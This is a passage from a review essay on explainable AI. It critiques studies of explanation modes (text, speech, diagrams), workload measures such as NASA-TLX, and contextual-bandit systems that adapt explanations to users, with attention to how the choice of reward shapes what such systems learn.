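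In a second experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of these explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations. Two modes of explanation would probably lead to similar accuracy in such a task even if one were much easier to understand, so researchers should first look for a task with room for improvement.

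The calculation is difficult when the case is an image or a long text. Every image is different, so an ideal user could appear perfectly accurate just by memorising the dataset. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and testing the result on new ones, but the estimated limit depends on the grouping. Doctors may also know things about a patient that aren't in the data, which would make the limit too low. If their unaided decisions reflect this knowledge, Guo and colleagues add those decisions to what the ideal user knows.

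Someone also has to choose the utilities, which is reasonable for a biopsy but harder for a loan customer who wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly. She may have no decision to make, but an explanation could still be valuable to her.

### What questionnaires and clocks miss about effort

People may rely on advice without checking it when checking seems like too much work. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people over-rely less when the answer matters more, such as when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss. A low-stakes experiment may therefore overestimate how often people skip a diagram that takes effort to read.

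The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is a standard questionnaire for measuring effort. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs to decide which contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight:

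$$\text{workload} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Here r_i is the rating on scale i, usually from 0 to 100, and w_i is its weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings.

That average can hide a large difference between modes. If a formula scores 30 points higher than a sentence for mental demand and the same on everything else, the average rises by only 5 points. Physical demand is also nearly irrelevant to reading an explanation. Reporting mental demand separately would be better, and five of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did measure it.

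The questionnaire doesn't distinguish useful effort from wasted effort. One reader might work hard because she is checking each step of an argument, and another because she can't tell what the arrows mean. Wang and colleagues found that graphs increased reported load both where they improved decisions and where they worsened them. People also usually answer after the task, when they may have forgotten which part was difficult.

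Time is easier to record but just as ambiguous. A short reading time, like the one for the added heat maps in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment, could mean that the explanation was clear, or that the reader skipped it or gave up. The before-and-after design helps a little, because it lets researchers separate the time people spend solving the case from the time they spend on the advice.

In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) measured workload in a laboratory with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. EEG doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, and it can track changes during a task. But a workload signal alone wouldn't show whether someone was evaluating the advice or struggling with the notation, so researchers need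 to combine measures of effort with a test of what people learned or decided.

### A formula for comparing voice and text

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (February 2026), Rajhans and Khawarey try to combine information, effort and trust in one framework for measuring how users are affected by "explanation modality", meaning whether they read or hear an explanation. Both versions consist of words, so the framework compares two channels for textual explanations. Its formulas have not yet been applied to images or formal output.

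It treats an explanation as a message. A program turns a feature attribution A into words, and the user forms a mental picture U of it. The share of information that she retains is

$$I_M = \frac{H(A) - H(A \mid U)}{H(A)}$$

H(A) is the entropy of the attributions, a measure of how uncertain we are about them before we know what the user understood, and H(A | U) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. I_M ranges from 0, when the user's understanding reveals nothing about the attributions, to 1, when it determines every value.

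Cognitive load depends on the explanation's duration D and the entropy of its message E:

$$L = \alpha D + \beta H(E)$$

Comprehension Efficiency (CE) is retained information per unit of load, and Trust Calibration Error (TCE) is the average gap between the user's trust T and the correctness Q of the AI's output. The overall score Φ combines them with chosen weights:

$$CE = \frac{I_M}{L}, \qquad TCE = \mathbb{E}\bigl[|T - Q|\bigr], \qquad \Phi = \lambda_1 CE - \lambda_2 TCE$$

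It makes sense to measure reliance, calibration and effort, because an explanation can be informative but exhausting, or easy to follow but misleading. However, the formulas for measuring them have serious problems.

Someone can retain all the information in an explanation and still interpret it backwards. If a loan customer consistently reads contributions that helped her as ones that hurt her, and vice versa, an observer who knew this could recover the original values exactly from her answers, so I_M would be 1. This mistake is realistic because people can easily misread the colours in a beeswarm plot.

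An explanation can also score high on CE while conveying very little information. A paragraph that conveys 80% of the information with a load of 8 scores 0.10, while a short phrase that conveys 20% with a load of 1 scores 0.20. But a customer may need the 80% that the phrase leaves out.

The comparison also depends on the constants α and β, which nobody has measured. Rajhans and Khawarey measure duration in words for text and in seconds for speech, and let α and β differ between the two, so whether a 60-word text counts as more demanding than a 25-second recording depends on the values a researcher chooses. Extending the formula to charts would be harder, because a chart has no fixed duration or word count.

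TCE has a different problem if researchers set Q to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which the definition seems to allow. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, a user who always reports 70% trust would have an error of 0.42, while one who always reports 100% would have an error of 0.30, so the overconfident user would score better. Researchers can avoid this by using the AI's probability of being right as Q, or by squaring the gaps, which gives 0.21 for the first user and 0.30 for the second.

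Rajhans and Khawarey tested the framework on 360 simulated samples, with invented feature attributions, assumed cognitive capacities and no human participants. Simulated text had higher comprehension efficiency, and simulated voice had lower calibration error. These results follow from the assumptions, so they can't validate the framework or provide evidence about readers and listeners.

The result for voice doesn't fit the stated assumptions well. Rajhans and Khawarey expect voice to raise trust without necessarily making the AI more accurate, and so to produce some over-trust. That should increase TCE unless people trusted the AI too little to begin with. Elsewhere they describe lower TCE as a sign of greater trust, which confuses trusting the AI more with trusting it the right amount.

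They also call the findings robust to the choice of weights, although detailed text scores best when comprehension has more weight, and spoken analogies score better when calibration has more weight. A single score hides the choice of weights, so reporting CE and TCE separately would be more useful.

Researchers could still measure retained information in an experiment with people. They could present the same contributions as sentences, bars and equations, and ask readers to reproduce them from memory. Comparing each answer with the original value would show how much readers remembered and whether they had reversed any signs.

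## Choosing the mode for each user while the system runs

An adaptive explainer chooses the mode while the system runs, and can change it from one user or moment to the next. On the Levels of Self-Explainability, this starts at Level 3, which no built system in the sample of Beyer and colleagues reaches. The explainer has to repeat four steps:

1. Estimate who the addressee is and what situation she is in, such as how much she knows and whether she is busy.
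2. Choose a mode, or decide not to explain.
3. Observe her response, such as a rating, a decision or a skipped picture.
4. Update the estimate before the next choice.

*Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (2025) proposes asking students which explanations they prefer when they join a learning system, then updating those preferences based on their behavior, such as skipping visuals. But a student who skips a chart may dislike charts or may have understood it at a glance, so the system could misjudge her preferences. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a program that tries to estimate the user's cognitive state and limits. The program then does nothing, suggests an action, or reminds the user of something important they saw earlier. Its reward balances the benefit of helping against the disruption of interrupting.

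Much of this work is still at the planning stage. For example, *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) describes how AI agents could adapt explanations to their readers and lists properties and research challenges, but it does not present a tested system.

### Rules written in advance

The simplest explainer follows fixed rules, which cover only the first two steps. Xu, Todi and colleagues (2023), in *XAIR*, wrote such rules for augmented-reality glasses, which display information over the wearer's view of the world. They drew on more than 100 papers, a survey of 506 people and workshops with 12 experts. Three of their guidelines affect the form of an explanation:

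- Use the same sensory channel as the AI's output, unless that channel is overloaded. If the output is a vibration, explain it in sound.
- For visual explanations, use mainly text, and add graphics only if they are easy to understand.
- Wait for the user to ask. Explain unprompted only if she has time and attention to spare, and either she is surprised, the output is new to her or the model is uncertain.

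Suppose a navigation app shows a detour on a driver's smart glasses. The explanation would normally be visual too, but she needs to watch the road, so the glasses speak it instead. Xu and colleagues call this a change of "modality", although the mode is still text.

Rules like these work from the first day and are easy to check, but they are only as good as the evidence behind them. The survey respondents looked at descriptions and pictures of everyday scenes and said what they would want. For scenes such as driving, they tended to prefer audio to visual explanations by 40%, but they weren't driving when they answered. The guideline to use text came from the experts, who thought text takes up less space and mental effort than graphics. Twelve people later tested the usability of glasses designed with the guidelines, but that test doesn't show whether the rules pick the form that people understand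 best. If a rule picks a worse form, it will keep doing so because it is fixed.

*Less or More* (2025) tested another fixed rule on 44 people using very small devices. A language model recommended actions, and in one condition its confidence determined how the device presented the explanation. Breaking the explanation into labelled parts made people faster and reduced their cognitive load, but satisfied them less than ordinary prose. The adaptive version raised trust and satisfaction less than always showing the structured explanation did. Higher trust is only good if the recommendations deserve it, so this result doesn't mean that the rule failed.

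### Learning from what users do

The other option is to let a program learn which mode works. A simple method is the contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The program sees a situation, picks one of several actions and receives a reward. It never finds out what another action would have earned. For a hospital's explainer, the parts might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
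| State (or context) | The doctor's experience, the type of scan, the AI's confidence |
| Actions | Text, heat map, both, or no explanation |
| Reward | 1 if the doctor's final decision is correct, otherwise 0 |

In state x, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,a) + b(x,a)$$

where r̂ is the average reward so far in similar situations and b is a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Suppose text has led to 18 correct decisions out of 24, and heat maps to 2 out of 3. If the bonus is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tries, text scores 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85 and the heat map scores 0.67 + 0.29 = 0.96. The program tries the heat map again. If the doctor then decides wrongly, the heat map's score falls to 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the next doctor in that situation gets text.

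The exploration bonus sometimes leads the program to give a user a worse explanation in order to learn. *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (2021) measures this as regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best available option. In a hospital, regret could include wrong diagnoses.

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a bandit algorithm on 80 people. It chose between kinds of help rather than modes of explanation, but the method would be the same for modes. In one task, 30 people each classified 100 pictures of animals with either no help, a model's prediction or labels from several other people. The researchers had blurred the evidence so that the best kind of help depended on the animal. One version of the bandit learned this, and people made significantly fewer errors with it than with any alternative, including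 a policy learned from other people's decisions.

In the other task, 50 people each answered 60 questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics, with or without a language model's answer. Most of them did better with the model's answer throughout, and the bandit was no better than always showing it. Learning therefore helps only if the best choice varies between people or situations, and the best explanation mode may not vary in every task. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual, rule-based and language explanations of an optimisation task, and found that having an explanation mattered but its format did not. A bandit could have learned only whether to show an explanation in that task.

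### The reward decides what the system becomes

A bandit finds whatever earns the reward, so a designer who picks the wrong reward will get a system that is good at the wrong thing. Here are invented results for doctors who each decide whether scans show a tumour. The AI is right about 70 scans out of 100:

| | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 65 of 70 | 62 of 70 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
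| Doctors satisfied | 80% | 60% |
| Agreement with the AI | 85% | 72% |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 82% |

A bandit algorithm would learn to show text if rewarded for satisfaction or agreement, but diagrams if rewarded for correct decisions. Rewarding satisfaction would also have selected the worse format in the Graphionale experiment.

Agreement is a convenient reward because a system can record it without questioning users. Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, use it in Ardent, a system that learns which explanations to show when a person and an AI disagree. They want explanations to persuade people when the AI is right and expose its mistakes when it is wrong. But the stated objective is to maximise how often people adopt the AI's proposal, which rewards persuasion in both cases. They hope to limit manipulation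 by allowing only established explanation methods. This only partly helps, because a program can still learn which of these methods makes people give in. Chan and colleagues report better performance in a user study, which is plausible if the AI was usually right, but the same reward would be harmful with an AI that was often wrong.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, compared rewards directly and chose between modes. People directed a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a coloured map of the important parts of the view, or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. Those for wrong suggestions included an irrelevant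 feature, such as the weather, which the researchers had trained people to notice.

In a preliminary study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular mode and led people to accept less of the wrong advice than maps did. Decision trees took longest to read and were the least popular, but people who used them made fewer consecutive mistakes. People did not do especially well with the mode they preferred.

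The adaptive assistant kept two sets of probabilities for each person. One, d_P, favoured the modes she said she wanted to see again, and the other, d_T, favoured the modes with which she made few wrong turns. It combined them as

$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

A neural network predicted her next turn, and λ was high if it predicted that she would get the turn right. Suppose she likes maps but makes mistakes with them, so d_P gives maps a 70% chance and d_T gives them 10%. She would then have a 64% chance of seeing a map at an easy junction with λ = 0.9, and a 22% chance at a hard one with λ = 0.2.

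In the main study, each of 60 people used this balanced assistant and one of four others. The assistant that followed only people's preferences got better ratings during the drive than the balanced one, but people accepted significantly more wrong advice from it and took longer routes. Its advantage in ratings seemed to disappear when people looked back on the drive.

The study gives much weaker support for personalisation itself. The balanced assistant beat one that chose modes at random, but it did not differ significantly from one that used only sentences or one that ignored preferences and rewarded performance alone. Silva and colleagues conclude that balancing will not do worse than the best single mode in a new task, so designers can skip the preliminary study. This conclusion is too strong because, if the groups were equal in size, only 15 people made each comparison, and a real disadvantage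 could easily have gone undetected.

Rewarding the system only for correct decisions can be a mistake if the user is supposed to learn. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the accuracy of current decisions and the user's learning as separate objectives. Its system can give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help. A medical student might make the best decision today with the recommendation, but learn more from an explanation that leaves the diagnosis to her. A simple bandit can't weigh this tradeoff because it ignores how the help it chooses now affects the user later.

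### When nobody knows the right answer

A system can reward correct decisions only if it has the correct answers. Silva and colleagues' simulator could calculate the best turn, and Bhatt and colleagues had the right label for every picture. Both groups list this reliance on known answers as a limitation. It is a serious limitation because a system that had the right answer at run time could usually just give it, and would have little need to work out which explanation helps people spot bad advice.

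Sometimes the correct answer is known only later. A biopsy may settle a diagnosis after a few weeks, and a bank finds out over time whether a customer repaid her loan. But doctors don't do biopsies on everyone, and the bank can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A bandit trained on these outcomes would learn mainly from cases where a doctor ordered a biopsy or the bank approved a loan.

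A partial remedy is to mix in occasional test cases with known answers. A hospital could show its doctors old scans with confirmed diagnoses, including some the AI got wrong, and update the bandit only on these old scans. Silva and colleagues did something similar at the start of their main study, when each person completed two calibration tasks so the assistant could learn about them.

The proportion of wrong advice in the test cases can change which mode a bandit learns to show. In the invented example above, diagrams are better when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but text is better once the AI is wrong less than about 11% of the time. If the designer saved time by putting wrong advice in half of the test cases, a bandit that didn't correct for this would learn to show diagrams even with a very accurate AI. The designer therefore has to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately,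 and weight them by how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use.

Test cases also provide information slowly. To detect the difference between 75% and 82% correct with the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 540 test decisions with each mode. If one scan in 20 is a test, that means more than 10,000 scans per mode, far too many for one doctor. A bandit can act on weaker evidence, but it will then often settle on the worse mode. It seems more sensible to pool results from many doctors, start everyone on the mode that works best on average, and change it for a particular doctor only if the evidence about her is strong.

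### What to adapt to

Pooling works only if the system groups people by something relevant, and even expertise may not be. Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, surveyed 58 people about explanations of office software and web browsers, and tested their knowledge of each with a six-question quiz. Knowledge had almost no correlation with how much detail people wanted (−0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers). Age, gender and profession did not significantly predict preferences either.

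The researchers ranked forms of explanation from short texts through videos and interactive training to live chat. For office software, people who knew more tended to prefer simpler forms (a correlation of −0.49), but for browsers the correlation was not significant (−0.11). The ranking mixes mode with length and interactivity, and people could choose several forms, so these results provide little evidence about how knowledge affects the choice between text and images. Short text was the most popular form for both kinds of software.

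With 53 to 57 answers, the survey makes a strong link between users' knowledge and the amount of detail they want unlikely, but a correlation of 0.2 in either direction would still fit the data. Participants stated their preferences without trying the explanations, and the explanations concerned ordinary software functions, not an AI's decisions. The survey gives good reason not to assume that experts want more detail, but it can't show whether experts and beginners would perform better with different explanations.

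The situation may be a better basis than the user for choosing a mode, as the XAIR guideline on overloaded channels suggests. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested something close to that guideline in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. People cooked soup with an AI partner in a fast video game that kept their eyes busy. The partner announced its current task, such as fetching an onion, in a bar at the bottom of the screen for fourteen people and in a synthetic voice, with the same wording, for ten. Another fourteen got no messages.

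| | Written | Spoken | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 113 | 116 | 125 |
| Improvement per session, in points | 8.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Felt bond with the partner, from 1 to 7 | 4.26 | 3.23 | 4.65 |

Neither the scores nor the rates of improvement differed significantly, and written and spoken messages led to similar ratings of mental demand. But several people who received written messages didn't notice them until late in the game. One noticed them only in the last of four sessions, which was also that person's best.

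Speech solved that problem but significantly weakened the bond people felt with their partner. Fernandes and Sardinha think this is because the partner reconsidered its task at every moment, so it often announced one thing and did another, and people notice this more easily when the announcement is spoken. Some of the players' comments fit this explanation. The synthetic voice may also have put people off, since its quality depended on each person's browser.

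The sample is too small to show that speech and writing work equally well. Given the published averages and spreads, the true difference in scores could plausibly be anything from about 17 points in favour of writing to 23 in favour of speech. A sample of this size can reveal a large effect, like the one on the bond, and a practical failure, like messages that people never see, but it gives a designer no basis for deciding which players should get speech and which should get writing. There is little other evidence, as the only spoken explanations in the survey by Zhang and colleagues came from a study of smart glasses.

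The unnoticed messages would also distort a bandit's results. If a player ignores the bar at the bottom of the screen and then makes a mistake, the program will record a failure for text, even though she never read it. The explainer should record whether the user saw or heard the explanation, for instance by tracking her gaze or asking her to open it, and treat a missed explanation as a separate outcome. It might be better to move the text than to replace it with speech or a picture.
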